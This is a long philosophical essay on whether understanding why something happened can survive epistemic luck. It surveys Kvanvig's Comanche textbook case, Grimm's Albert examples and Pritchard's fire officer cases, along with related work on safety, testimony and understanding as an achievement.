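# Does Understanding Require a Non-Lucky Connection to the Mechanism Explained?

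## What understanding, knowledge and luck mean in this debate

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and in recent decades many epistemologists have turned to understanding. One of their disputes is about people who arrive at a correct explanation by luck. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives an example. A vase falls from a table and smashes. Stan, who remembers little of the night before, wrongly thinks he broke it. To escape the blame, he tells his roommate Albert that the dog bumped into the table, and Albert believes him. Stan's invented story happens to be true. The vase fell because the dog bumped into the table.

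Albert now has the true explanation, and he can see how a dog could knock over a vase. But the dog played no part in how he came to believe it, since Stan would have told the same story even if the dog had been asleep in the next room. Some philosophers think Albert can still understand why the vase fell, because understanding requires only a true explanation and a grasp of how it works. Others hold that this sort of luck prevents understanding just as it prevents knowledge, and still others think the answer depends on the kind of luck.

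### Understanding-why, factivity and grasping

This debate is about understanding-why, which some authors call explanatory understanding, as in "I understand why the house burnt down." A person understands why something is the case by grasping a correct explanation of it. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, such as chemistry or a period of history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, it can help to think of that subject matter as a system whose parts depend on one another. Someone who reads a history book may gain both kinds of understanding, learning why one battle went as it did and how the events of the whole war were connected, but a conclusion about one kind does not automatically apply to the other.

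Most writers take understanding-why to be factive, meaning that you can't understand why something happened if your relevant beliefs are false. In Grimm's example, you open a refrigerator, find the light off and the inside warm, and notice that the cord is out of the wall. You conclude that the refrigerator stopped because someone unplugged it. But perhaps a short circuit had already broken it, and someone pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire. Then you don't understand why it stopped, however strongly you feel that you do. Objectual understanding leaves more room for error, since an expert with one false belief about a minor point still understands her field. Jonathan Kvanvig, whose work set off much of the debate about luck, therefore requires truth only of the beliefs central to a subject.

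Catherine Elgin rejects even that. Scientists explain how real gases behave using an ideal gas that does not exist, and she thinks such "felicitous falsehoods" are often essential to understanding. Hannon replies in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* that an idealisation can help someone reach understanding, but what they come to understand must still be true, or nearly so. The debate about luck can proceed without settling this, since the people in its test cases all have true explanations.

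Having a true explanation is not enough for understanding. A student can memorise the causes of a war without understanding it. The student lacks what philosophers call grasping, which means seeing how a phenomenon depends on what explains it and being able to reason from that dependence. If Albert grasps the explanation of the broken vase, he can work out that it would not have broken had the dog been outdoors, and that a large enough cat could also have broken it.

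Accounts of grasping differ in ways that bear on luck. Alison Hills lists six abilities, among them following someone else's explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusions in similar cases. All six concern what a person can do with an explanation once she has it, so Albert might have all of them. Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, argues that grasping also requires a reliable ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. That requirement concerns how the person came to accept the explanation, and Albert does poorly on it because he would have believed a story about a cat just as readily.

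### The received view, and why luck tests it

Philosophers of science have usually held that understanding-why is explanatory knowledge, the knowledge that one thing holds because of another. Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, follows earlier authors in calling this the received view. Peter Lipton argued that someone who understands has no special "super-knowledge", only more ordinary knowledge, "knowledge of causes". The idea goes back to Aristotle. In Hannon's example, to understand why your eyes are watering is to know that they are watering because you are chopping onions.

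The view is appealing partly because understanding would not need its own theory. To explain how people come to understand the world, epistemologists would only need to explain how people come to know certain propositions. But if the view is wrong, they may have neglected a greater intellectual good by concentrating on knowledge.

Ordinary language does not settle how understanding why relates to knowing why. French and German have separate verbs for the two, which suggests that they are different states. But as Paulina Sliwa has pointed out, "I understand why it happened, but I don't know why it happened" sounds wrong, which suggests that whoever understands also knows.

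Luck provides a sharper test of whether understanding-why is a kind of knowledge. Epistemologists broadly agree that some kinds of luck are incompatible with knowledge. If a person's true explanation is lucky in one of those ways and she still understands, then she understands without knowing, and understanding-why cannot be a kind of knowledge. A defender of the received view can reply either that she doesn't understand or that she knows after all.

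The opposite result, that the same luck destroys both knowledge and understanding, would prove less. The received view would survive, but the two states might still differ in some other respect. Khalifa thinks that the best-known cases of lucky understanding fail, but does not claim that their failure establishes the received view.

### Gettier's lesson

The idea that knowledge excludes luck goes back at least to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates observes that jurors can reach a true belief through hearsay or a clever speech and still lack knowledge. Until 1963, most epistemologists supposed that a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it.

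That year Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells with slight changes, Smith is waiting for a job interview when she overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. She also watches Nelson count out ten coins and put them back in her pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith herself will get the job, and she also happens to have exactly ten coins in her pocket. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet hardly anyone would say that she knows it.

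Gettier's lesson is that justification that leaves any room for error also leaves room for this kind of accident. Requiring evidence that guarantees the truth would prevent such accidents, but it would also rule out nearly all empirical knowledge, because people almost never have such evidence about the world. Forbidding reasoning from false premises isn't enough either. In a case due to Brian Skyrms, Pete strikes a match of a brand that has always lit, and expects it to light. This match is defective and friction would not have lit it, but a burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes it. Everything Pete relies on is true, and so is his prediction, but the match lights through a process that has nothing to do with his reasons for expecting it to.

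Epistemic luck is luck in a belief's being true. The term is also used more loosely for any good fortune that helps someone reach a true belief. Luck in this looser sense is everywhere and usually doesn't prevent knowledge. For example, the lone survivor of a plane crash is extremely lucky to be alive, but she still knows that she survived. Pritchard (2004) argued in *Epistemic Luck* that several varieties of luck are compatible with knowledge. The dispute over understanding concerns three varieties.

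### Three kinds of luck

Intervening luck, also called Gettier-style luck, comes between a belief and the fact that makes it true, so that the fact did not produce the belief. In Khalifa's version of the standard example, which is Roderick Chisholm's, a shepherd called Abel looks out over his pasture, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the pasture. The animal is a shaggy dog, but a real sheep stands behind it, out of Abel's sight. His belief is true, but the sheep did not cause it.

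With environmental luck, the belief is properly connected to the fact, but misleading surroundings could easily have made it false. Alvin Goldman published the classic case in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. Bonnie is driving through the country, sees a barn in a field and correctly believes that it is a barn. She does not know that most of the apparent barns in this county are façades, which she could not have distinguished from real barns. Her belief is still properly connected to the fact, because she holds it as a result of seeing the real barn.

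Evidential luck is luck in coming to have one's evidence. Mylan Engel distinguished it from luck in whether one's belief is true given that evidence. Suppose a robber's mask slips for a moment during a hold-up, and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. If she had been looking at the cash drawer, she would not have known who he was. Engel concluded that the teller knows who robbed the bank, and few people would disagree. She was lucky to get a clear look, but given what she saw, it was not a matter of luck that her belief was true.

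### The safety principle

Duncan Pritchard has tried to say precisely what separates the teller from Abel and Bonnie. His principle speaks of possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone, and a world is nearby if it differs only a little from the actual one. In the version that Khalifa quotes, a person's belief is safe if and only if it continues to be true

- in most nearby worlds where she forms her belief about the matter in the same way as she actually does, and
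- in all the very close nearby worlds where she does so.

The demand about very close worlds is meant to deal with lottery cases. Someone who believes before the draw that her lottery ticket will lose is right in almost all nearby worlds, but many epistemologists deny that she knows it. A world where her ticket wins could differ from ours only in how a few balls fall. If that makes it a very close world, her belief is not safe.

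In the shepherd case, Abel's belief is unsafe because the sheep could easily have wandered to the far side of the hill while the dog stayed where it was. Abel would have looked in the same way and formed the same belief, and it would have been false. Bonnie's belief is also unsafe, because there could easily have been a façade in that field instead of a barn, and she would have believed the same thing.

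The words "in the same way" make the teller's case different. In many nearby worlds the mask stays on, but she then forms no belief about who the robber is, or only guesses, so those worlds do not count against her. In the nearby worlds where she forms her belief by seeing the man's face in good light, it is true. Albert does no better than the shepherd, because Stan could just as easily have blamed the cat, and Albert would have believed him.

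Safety therefore groups intervening luck with environmental luck and separates both from evidential luck. As Khalifa notes, it does not distinguish Abel's case from Bonnie's. The two cases differ in what caused the belief. A barn caused Bonnie's belief that there was a barn, whereas a dog caused Abel's belief that there was a sheep. Philosophers who think that only intervening luck harms understanding must rest their case on this causal difference, since both beliefs could equally have been false.

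Avram Hiller and Ram Neta criticize the principle by constructing beliefs that are both safe and lucky. Suppose Smith has strong but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and she infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. She knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent. Her inferred belief is true in every nearby world because Brown wins no Grammy in any of them, but she is still right by accident. This weakness matters particularly for explanations because many causal regularities hold in all nearby worlds, so a person who picked one up from a worthless source could have a safe belief about it.

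The claim that Bonnie lacks knowledge is less secure than philosophers once assumed. Several think she does know she is looking at a barn, and Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge the way intervening luck does. If that is right, someone with an environmentally lucky explanation may both understand and know, so such cases cannot show that understanding differs from knowledge.

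### The positions

Evidential luck can't be used to test the received view, because it is compatible with knowledge. Philosophers disagree about the other two kinds, intervening and environmental luck. Kvanvig thinks neither prevents understanding, because a belief's etiology, or how it came about, matters for knowledge but not for understanding. Pritchard holds that intervening luck destroys understanding but environmental luck does not. He connects this view with the idea that understanding is a cognitive achievement, a success due to the person's own ability. Grimm, Khalifa and Kenneth Boyd reject lucky understanding, though Khalifa adds that if environmentally lucky understanding is possible, it is always inferior to what the corresponding knowledge would provide.

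That fallback raises a question of degree, because one person can understand why something happened better than another. We can ask whether a lucky person can understand at all, and also whether she can understand as well as someone who was not lucky. Belkoniene answers yes to both for environmental luck. On his account, intervening luck is compatible with outright understanding, but it leaves the person with an incomplete explanation, so she falls short of the fullest understanding.

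| Position | Held by | Intervening luck | Environmental luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck never matters | Kvanvig | Harmless | Harmless |
| Only intervening luck matters | Pritchard | Destroys understanding | Harmless |
| Both kinds matter | Grimm, Khalifa, Boyd | Destroys understanding | Destroys understanding, or at least makes it inferior (Khalifa) |
| Luck matters only to completeness | Belkoniene | Leaves the explanation incomplete | Harmless |

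## The Comanche textbook and true explanations from bad sources

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig uses an example to defend the view that luck never matters to understanding. DePaul and Grimm's *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge* (2007) calls the book a pioneering work of "value-driven epistemology", which holds that a theory of knowledge or understanding should help explain why people value it.

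A reader works through a textbook chapter on the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. Everything she comes to believe is true. She sees how the facts fit together and can answer any relevant question correctly and confidently. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those instead. If she had, almost everything she believed about the Comanche would have been false.

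Many epistemologists would say that she doesn't know what she has read, because she is right by accident. Kvanvig thinks she still understands it. In a passage that Grimm quotes, Kvanvig grants that understanding requires true beliefs, but says that once they are true, what is distinctive about understanding "is internal to cognition". On his view, it consists in seeing how the pieces of a body of information explain one another, and it doesn't matter how the reader came by the information.

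Grimm calls this position understanding internalism. Linda Zagzebski holds a more extreme view, that nobody can understand something without also understanding that she understands it. Kvanvig's reader can't tell by introspection whether her book is accurate, so she can't tell for certain whether she understands. A second reader might study an identical copy in a library where all the other books are accurate too. The two readers would have the same true beliefs and see the same connections between them, so on Kvanvig's view they would understand equally well.

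Kvanvig also appeals to how we would describe the case. He argues that we can call the reader lucky to understand the Comanche but not lucky to know about them, because knowledge rules out this kind of luck. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the teller who glimpsed the bank robber's face was lucky to know who he was. If picking up the right book is similar, the reader may also be lucky to know about the Comanche.

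The example also leaves open which kind of understanding she has. Kvanvig credits her with a historical understanding of Comanche dominance, which sounds like objectual understanding. Grimm asks whether she understands why the Comanche dominated the plains. Someone can have objectual understanding despite a few false beliefs, so it would be unsurprising if they could also have it despite a few lucky ones. Kvanvig's critics focus on understanding-why, which is the harder case for him.

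### Albert's vision

Grimm opens his reply with a case about Albert that doesn't involve a book. The version in which Albert believes his roommate's story about the dog comes from a footnote. In the main version, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee, and he "sees" his dog bump into the table and the vase crash to the floor. By coincidence, the hallucination exactly matches what is happening. Albert concludes that the vase fell because the dog bumped the table.

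As in the footnote, Albert has the true explanation and sees how it works, so he has everything Kvanvig requires. Yet Grimm thinks we are tempted to say that Albert doesn't understand why the vase fell. The drug could just as easily have made him see a cat, a squirrel or a Frisbee hit the table, and he would have believed that instead.

The footnote addresses the technical worry that a belief produced by a hallucination may not be about the dog in the room. If it isn't, Albert has no true belief about that dog, and Kvanvig would not credit him with understanding anyway. The roommate's lie avoids this problem because it is clearly about the real dog. Grimm also describes a case of environmental luck, in which an onlooker sees a blacksmith's hammer shatter a chestnut in misleading surroundings.

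Anyone who shares the intuition about Albert has a reason to reject understanding internalism, but not everyone shares it. An unsigned paper, *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding*, replies on Kvanvig's behalf that the word "understand" is ambiguous. In one sense, a person understands the world better whenever she learns a fact about it, even a fact that explains nothing. Someone who thought that Salzburg was the capital of Austria improves her understanding in this sense when she learns that the capital is Vienna. Albert lacks this knowledge-based understanding because he doesn't know that the dog caused the fall, and on this account the intuition about him reflects only that lack. He still has explanatory understanding, because he has a correct explanation, and where an explanation came from doesn't make it better or worse.

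The same paper contains a challenge to Grimm. Albert can explain why the vase fell. If he still doesn't understand why it fell, then having an explanation is not enough for understanding, which is odd, since people ask for explanations in order to understand. One possible answer is that Albert can only produce the right sentence. If we learned about the drug, we would stop relying on anything he told us about the vase. But this only shows that Albert is an unreliable witness, and Kvanvig never claimed otherwise.

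However, someone who denies that Albert understands *why* the vase fell seems to be talking about the explanation, not just about whether he has learned a fact. If a defender of lucky understanding can always reply that such a judgement uses the other sense of "understand", no judgement could count against her view. She would need an independent way to tell the two senses apart in questions about why things happen. *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* does not supply one, since it contains no positive account of explanatory understanding.

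### Good and bad sources, good and bad environments

Even if Albert's case refutes internalism, Kvanvig could still be right that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. He needs only one example of a person who understands without knowing, and the Comanche reader might be one. Grimm therefore examines every way of filling in the details of her case. In what he calls a Comanche-style case, a person forms true beliefs by trusting some source. Either the source is unreliable, like a crystal ball that happens to get something right, or it is reliable but she could easily have trusted an unreliable one, as when she learns the theory of relativity from the only honest man in a room full of pathological liars. Kvanvig does not say clearly which kind of case he has in mind.

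Grimm defines a good source on a subject as one that is more likely than not to provide accurate information about it, or at least meets whatever standard of reliability we set. Someone with a good memory is a good source about the past, unlike someone who consults a Ouija board. A person's information environment is good if most of the sources within easy reach are good. If you need directions and eleven of the twelve people at an intersection would send you the wrong way, you are in a bad environment, even if you happen to ask the one who would send you the right way.

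The two distinctions yield four combinations. Grimm draws one chart of them on Kvanvig's behalf and another for his own view. The entries show only what is possible, because even a good source in a good environment doesn't guarantee knowledge. For example, a reader might have misleading evidence that her excellent book is a hoax.

| Source | Environment | Kvanvig, as Grimm reads him | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
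| Good | Good | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
| Good | Bad | Understanding only | Knowledge and understanding, depending on the details |
| Bad | Good | Understanding only | Neither |
| Bad | Bad | Understanding only | Neither |

Grimm has to remove "understanding only" from three rows. He argues that the reader doesn't understand when her source is bad, but that she can still know when a good source is in a bad environment.

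### The historian, the reporter and the lightning bolt

Grimm's example of a bad source is a textbook whose author explains why the Comanche dominated the plains. The explanation, which Grimm admits he made up, is that the Comanche had a barter economy, barter economies tend to make people competitive and cunning, and competitive and cunning people win battles. In the example, all of this is true, but the author's research was shoddy. He concluded that barter makes people competitive and cunning after looking at a single society, and he didn't control for any other influence. Grimm says the author therefore doesn't understand why the Comanche dominated the plains. If the author doesn't, it is hard to see how his readers could.

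Kvanvig can resist the claim about the author, who has a true explanation and sees how it works, which is all that Kvanvig requires. Grimm replies in a footnote that if people could gain understanding so carelessly, it would be hard to see why we need sociologists, economists and historians with established methods. But Kvanvig can agree that we need them, because careless research usually produces false explanations, which don't give understanding on his view either. We may also want to be sure that our explanations are right. Belkoniene suggests that science aims both at understanding and at knowing that one's explanations are correct, and that this knowledge adds to understanding but isn't necessary for it.

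A reader might seem to do better with a book that contains only facts, because she would have to put the explanation together herself and her achievement would look entirely internal. To test this, Grimm imagines that the book is by a nineteenth-century version of Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who fabricated stories. This writer did no research and made up his claims about the Comanche. By an enormous coincidence they are all true, and a clever reader assembles them into a correct account of why the Comanche dominated the plains. Grimm accepts that she has accomplished something, but he denies that she now understands why they dominated the plains. He thinks that would take a stronger or "less accidental" connection to the Comanche themselves.

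In Grimm's most extreme case, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact replica of an accurate book about the Comanche. According to Grimm, someone who read it might come to understand the logic of the story, or how things depend on one another in some merely possible tribe, but she would understand nothing about the actual Comanche. To answer the objection that marks made by lightning don't refer to anyone, Grimm supposes that the reader had already learned about the Comanche in the normal way, so that she has the right people in mind when she sees the name.

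The lightning-made book helps separate two explanations of what goes wrong. Grimm says Albert could too easily have been mistaken, which means his belief was unsafe. He says the readers of the bad books lack a connection to the Comanche. These two faults usually occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose the lightning struck a century ago, and the book has been the only one on the Comanche in the town library ever since. In every nearby world where a reader looks up the Comanche, she reads this book and forms the same true beliefs. She could have been wrong only if the lightning had struck differently long before she was born. Her beliefs are therefore safe, at least if worlds with such a different past are not nearby. If she still doesn't understand, it must be because no fact about the Comanche influenced what she read.

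This helps Grimm by showing what his verdicts should rest on, but Kvanvig can still reject them. The reader of the lightning-made book could answer questions about what would have happened if the Comanche economy had been different just as well as a historian who had learned the same facts from archives. Kvanvig can say that this ability is what we care about when we ask whether someone understands, while Grimm can say that she has mastered a story that fits the Comanche only by luck. Neither has an argument here that would persuade someone with the opposite intuition.

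A bad source also matters less when the reader can check it. Khalifa imagines Mira, who can tell correct explanations of a house fire from incorrect ones no matter who offers them. A historian with the same kind of skill who read the careless author's book could compare his barter theory with what she knows about other societies, and she would have rejected it if it had been wrong. She would probably understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, but she would also know why, so her case doesn't give Kvanvig an example of understanding without knowledge. It doesn't contradict Grimm's verdict either, because that verdict concerns people who take the book's word.

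### Hawthorne's schoolchildren

In Kvanvig's most promising version of the case, the reader has an accurate book by an expert, surrounded by bad books. Grimm is willing to grant that she can understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, but he disputes the claim that she can't know why they did, using an example from John Hawthorne.

In Hawthorne's example, six children each pick one of six books at random and look up the capital of Austria. Five of the books contain misinformation. One child learns "Belgrade", another "Lisbon", and another "Vienna". Hawthorne asks someone who watched this which of the children knows the capital, or how many of them know. In his experience, people pick the child whose book said "Vienna", even though that child got the right book by luck, rather than saying that none of the children know.

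Grimm explains their answer by distinguishing two places where luck could enter. The child was lucky to get this book, but its author did not name the right city by luck. To check the explanation, he changes the story so that all six books were written with the help of a Ouija board. One gives the capital as "Oog", another as "Tuyy", and another as "Vienna". We are now much less inclined to say that the third child knows the capital of Austria. The same reasoning applies to the Comanche textbook. If its author was an expert, the reader was lucky only in her choice of book, and she can both know and understand what she read.

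Hawthorne's example gives Grimm weaker support than this suggests. Hawthorne adds that if you bet five dollars that a certain child doesn't know that Vienna is the capital, you will pay as soon as you are convinced that the child believes it. You won't ask how the child found out, even if you suspect that the information came from someone who normally lies. If he is right, people sometimes use "know" for any true belief, and in that loose sense the child with the Ouija-board book knows too. So the onlookers' answer supports Grimm only if they had a stricter sense in mind, and the example doesn't show that they did. Asking which of the children knows also invites people to name one. The bank teller would be a better example for Grimm, because she seems to know, even in the strict sense, who robbed the bank.

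Grimm thinks that a good source in a bad environment does not always provide knowledge. Suppose that before she found the Comanche book, the reader had picked up twenty books about dinosaurs, space exploration and other subjects, all full of lies, and believed every word. When she then reads the one accurate book, we hesitate to say that she knows what it has taught her, or that she understands it. Grimm says that our judgements about knowledge and understanding "sway together", meaning that a change in the story that makes us doubt one also makes us doubt the other.

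If judgements of knowledge and understanding always change together, Kvanvig has no example of understanding without knowledge. The charts can't establish that they do, because they record whether knowledge and understanding are possible in a given combination, and both could be possible there without occurring in the same people. The evidence has to come from comparing cases one by one, and Grimm compares only a few. Adding the twenty bad books also changes more than the reader's luck, because it shows that she believes whatever she reads, which might lower our opinion of her in every respect. Belkoniene denies that the two judgements always change together, and Pritchard, who thinks the reader of a reliable textbook among bad ones understands without knowing, must deny it too.

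### Learning from someone who does not understand

Kevin Morris answered the argument about bad sources in *A Defense of Lucky Understanding* (2012). He thinks luck is compatible with understanding-why, and he tries to explain why it seems otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that when we hear that a book is true only by luck, we notice that its writer doesn't understand the subject. We then assume the reader can't understand it either, because nobody can pass on an understanding she lacks. Grimm reasons in much the same way about the shoddy historian.

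Morris rejects the assumption. A writer may fail to understand simply because he doesn't endorse what he has written. A reader who does endorse it may therefore understand the subject even though the writer didn't.

An example from Jennifer Lackey makes this plausible. Stella is a creationist who teaches evolution reliably and to the highest professional standards. Lackey argues that Stella's pupils can come to know things about evolution that Stella doesn't know, because she doesn't believe them. A version of this case that concerns understanding instead of knowledge seems to support Morris, because the pupils gain an understanding that their teacher lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, presents it as an objection to him.

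Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, develops a similar case. Lilith, a science teacher, privately believes that global warming is a natural process. When her principal asks for a seminar on climate change, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and teaches what they contain. Lilith understands the theory that human activity is warming the planet and can draw inferences from it. On a school trip to the Alps, for example, she could explain that a retreating glacier will probably be gone in a hundred years unless emissions fall. But she doesn't understand why the planet is warming, because she thinks the theory is false. Her pupils assume that she believes what she tells them, so they believe it too and come to understand why the planet is warming.

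One could object that Lilith only passes on an understanding that climate scientists already had. Malfatti responds by adding a discovery to the example. Lilith's sister Yael, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that the rat population in the south is growing rapidly. Lilith works out that, if the theory is correct, rising temperatures and water shortages could have killed off the cats that prey on the rats. In the example, this is what happened, and no scientist has thought of it. When Lilith shares her reasoning with her pupils, they become the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

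If Lilith's pupils understand, Grimm cannot infer that a reader doesn't understand just because the author didn't. But the pupils' understanding isn't lucky, because their beliefs are properly connected to the facts. Scientists studied the climate, Yael observed the rats, and Lilith reported and reasoned carefully, whatever she privately believed. Her pupils probably both know and understand why the planet is warming. The reporter's readers have no such connection to the facts, because he never investigated anything.

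Morris's explanation also fits some of Grimm's cases better than others. It fits the reporter, who presumably didn't believe his own inventions. But the shoddy historian believed his theory, so if he didn't understand, the reason wasn't that he failed to endorse it. Nobody told Albert anything in the drugged-coffee version, and the book created by lightning had no author. People who deny understanding in those cases can't be relying on the assumption that a speaker must understand what she passes on. They must think something else is missing, which could be a connection to the facts, as Grimm suggests.

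### Mixing good sources with bad

In *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, Rohwer (2014) points out that in the cases Kvanvig's critics use, all of the person's information comes from a bad source, and thinks this is why we deny that she understands. Scientific understanding is often different, because it comes from collaboration. So Rohwer constructs a case in which a person's understanding combines information from several sources, some good and some bad, and the information from the bad sources is true by intervening luck. Rohwer holds that such a person can understand without knowing, and concludes that understanding is not a species of knowledge.

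Suppose an ecologist wants to find out why the fish in a lake have died. One colleague finds that fertiliser is washing into the lake from nearby farms, another that the fertiliser feeds algae, and a third that the decaying algae use up the oxygen in the water. All three have done careful work. A fourth colleague reports that the fish suffocated, but he never examined them and made up the result, which happens to be true. The ecologist puts the four reports together and correctly concludes that the fish died because of the fertiliser. It would be harsh to say that she understands nothing, as Grimm might say of the reporter's readers.

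She understands why the lake lost its oxygen, and she also knows why, because three careful colleagues established it. She doesn't know why the fish died, since no one has ruled out a disease. To challenge the received view, Rohwer's verdict would have to cover the fish as well as the lake, and that is much less obvious, though it is easy to credit her with understanding the whole story because she understands part of it.

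If luck affects only a less important detail, the ecologist more clearly has understanding, but she also has knowledge. Suppose the fourth colleague examined the fish properly and made up only the date of the first death. The ecologist then both understands and knows why the fish died, because her explanation doesn't depend on the date. Rohwer's conclusion follows only if the lucky information is important enough to prevent knowledge of the explanation but not important enough to prevent understanding.

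The best hope for such a case is that understanding comes in degrees. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, and a scientist has good evidence for nine of them and a lucky true belief about the tenth. She can't know the whole explanation, since that would require knowing every step. But she might still see well enough how the phenomenon came about to count as understanding it. A defender of the received view could reply that she knows most of the explanation, and that she understands to the extent that she knows. Her understanding would then still consist of knowledge, though incomplete knowledge.

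The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rohwer as arguing that understanding is fully compatible with both intervening and environmental luck. A case that mixes good and bad sources can't establish that much. If we replaced the ecologist's careful colleagues, one at a time, with people who make up their results and happen to be right, she would end up in the same position as the reporter's readers. If luck were harmless, she would understand just as well after each replacement. If instead we become less willing to say that she understands, then luck does reduce her understanding, and the good sources had been making up for it.

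So at most the mixed case shows that someone can understand a mechanism despite a little luck. That could be enough to refute the received view, but it is much weaker than Kvanvig's internalism, which implies that the ecologist would understand just as well if all of her colleagues had made up their results. Rohwer could go further and say that our intuitions about purely bad sources are mistaken, but a case in which most of the information comes from good sources gives us no reason to think so.

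## The fire officer and understanding as an achievement

Pritchard (2009) argues in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* that only intervening luck destroys understanding, a position between Grimm's and Kvanvig's. He supports this mainly with a pair of cases about a house fire.

Bert comes home to find his house in flames. He asks someone dressed as a fire officer what caused the fire, and the person says it was faulty wiring. The person is actually on the way to a costume party, has no idea what caused the fire, and makes up an answer that happens to be true.

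Ernie also comes home to a burning house, asks someone dressed as a fire officer, and hears that faulty wiring caused the fire. He happens to have asked a real fire officer who knows the cause. But everyone else in uniform at the scene is a party guest. If Ernie had asked one of them, he would have heard something false and believed it.

Pritchard thinks neither man knows why his house burnt down. Bert's luck is intervening, because the wiring had no influence on what the guest told him. Ernie's luck is environmental, like Bonnie's when she sees the one real barn among façades. But Pritchard thinks that Ernie, unlike Bert, understands why his house burnt down, because Ernie has all the true beliefs he needs and got them in the right way.

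Kvanvig would say that Bert does understand, and so would Morris, who thinks people can gain understanding from an informant who lacks it. Pritchard therefore needs to explain why Ernie got his beliefs in the right way and Bert did not.

### The argument from achievement

His explanation is that understanding is a kind of achievement. The argument has seven steps.

1. An achievement is a success that someone owes mainly to her own ability. A skilled archer who hits the bull's eye has an achievement, but a blindfolded beginner who hits it does not.
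2. Intervening luck prevents achievement. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The archer has shown skill and hit the target, but she hit it because of the second gust.
3. Environmental luck does not prevent achievement. Suppose an archer picks one of several targets at random and hits it. Invisible force fields protect all the other targets and would have repelled his arrow. He could easily have failed, but nothing interfered with the shot he took, so hitting the target is still his achievement.
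4. The same is true of cognitive achievements, where the success is a true belief. The shepherd who mistakes a dog for a sheep doesn't owe the truth of his belief to his eyesight. Bonnie does owe the truth of hers to her eyesight, because she sees a real barn.
5. Luck affects understanding in the same way. Bert doesn't understand, and Ernie does.
6. Knowledge is different. Bonnie has a cognitive achievement but doesn't know that she is looking at a barn. People can also know things without any achievement of their own. After an ordinary fire, with no party guests around, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burnt the house down. The boy now knows why it burnt down, but most of the credit belongs to other people. He also has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burnt down.
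7. Understanding, unlike knowledge, is therefore always a cognitive achievement.

Pritchard's last step is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Whiting (2012) points out in *Epistemic Value and Achievement* that even if understanding and achievement both tolerate environmental luck, sharing that one feature doesn't make one a kind of the other. The boy's case doesn't establish that understanding is a kind of achievement, because it is only an example of someone who lacks both, and Pritchard has to show that nobody ever understands without an achievement.

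The account applies differently to the two versions of the Comanche textbook case. A reader who happens to pick up an expert's book among many bad ones is in Ernie's position. She understands why the Comanche dominated the plains, but she doesn't know why. A reader whose book was written by a reporter who made everything up is in Bert's position, and neither understands nor knows why. So Pritchard can accept what Grimm says about the reporter while keeping Kvanvig's original reader as an example of understanding without knowledge.

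### Who deserves the credit?

The readers and the householders all rely on someone else, which is a problem for the account. In 2014 Pritchard wrote that nobody can come to understand something mainly by trusting another person's word, however authoritative that person is. Yet Ernie learned the cause of the fire by trusting the officer's word.

Ernie knows roughly how bad wiring can overheat and set fire to a house, so he can connect the officer's answer with his other beliefs. The boy can't do this, but Bert can. If the success that matters is making this connection, Bert has an achievement too. If it is having the true explanation, Ernie owes his success mainly to the fire officer, just as the boy owes his true belief to his father.

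Pritchard could require both that the person make the connection herself and that the truth of what she connects not be due to intervening luck. That gives the verdicts he wants. However, the second requirement concerns whether the informant's answer depended on what happened in the house, not Ernie's ability, and this is the only difference between Ernie and Bert.

Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, attacks the archer example. He grants that the archer hit a target because of his skill, but denies that the shot he fired was successful because of his skill. Carter argues that in most nearby situations, an equally skilled archer's arrow would have bounced off a force field. He compares the archer to Phil, a golfer who hits a ball into the hole from 300 yards. Everyone admires the stroke, but everyone, including Phil, knows that the ball went in by luck, because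 an equally skilful stroke would usually leave it somewhere near the hole.

By the same test, the truth of Bonnie's belief isn't mainly due to her eyesight. Carter is criticising Pritchard's theory of knowledge, but the objection would also apply to understanding. If understanding is an achievement and environmental luck prevents achievement, Ernie doesn't understand.

But the wind and the bounce of the ball helped Phil, and no golfer can control them that precisely, whereas the archer's skill took the arrow all the way to the target without any help. The force fields were somewhere else. Carter's test doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how often the same skill would have succeeded. It would also imply that a surgeon who performs a perfect operation doesn't succeed mainly through skill if the hospital's power could easily have failed, which is hard to believe.

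### The child who knows the cause

Pritchard offers the boy as an example of someone who knows why the house burnt down without understanding why. Grimm replies that if the boy has no idea how wiring could cause a fire, he may not grasp his father's sentence well enough to believe it, let alone know that it is true. If the boy has some idea, Grimm argues, he also has a little understanding, since understanding comes in degrees.

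Pritchard answers with an adult example. A chemist learns from an expert colleague that introducing oxygen caused a reaction. She knows what oxygen is and that it can cause reactions, so she certainly believes what she hears. But she couldn't say how oxygen produced this reaction, and she would refer anyone who asked to her colleague. Pritchard concludes that she knows why the reaction happened but doesn't understand why it happened, even a little.

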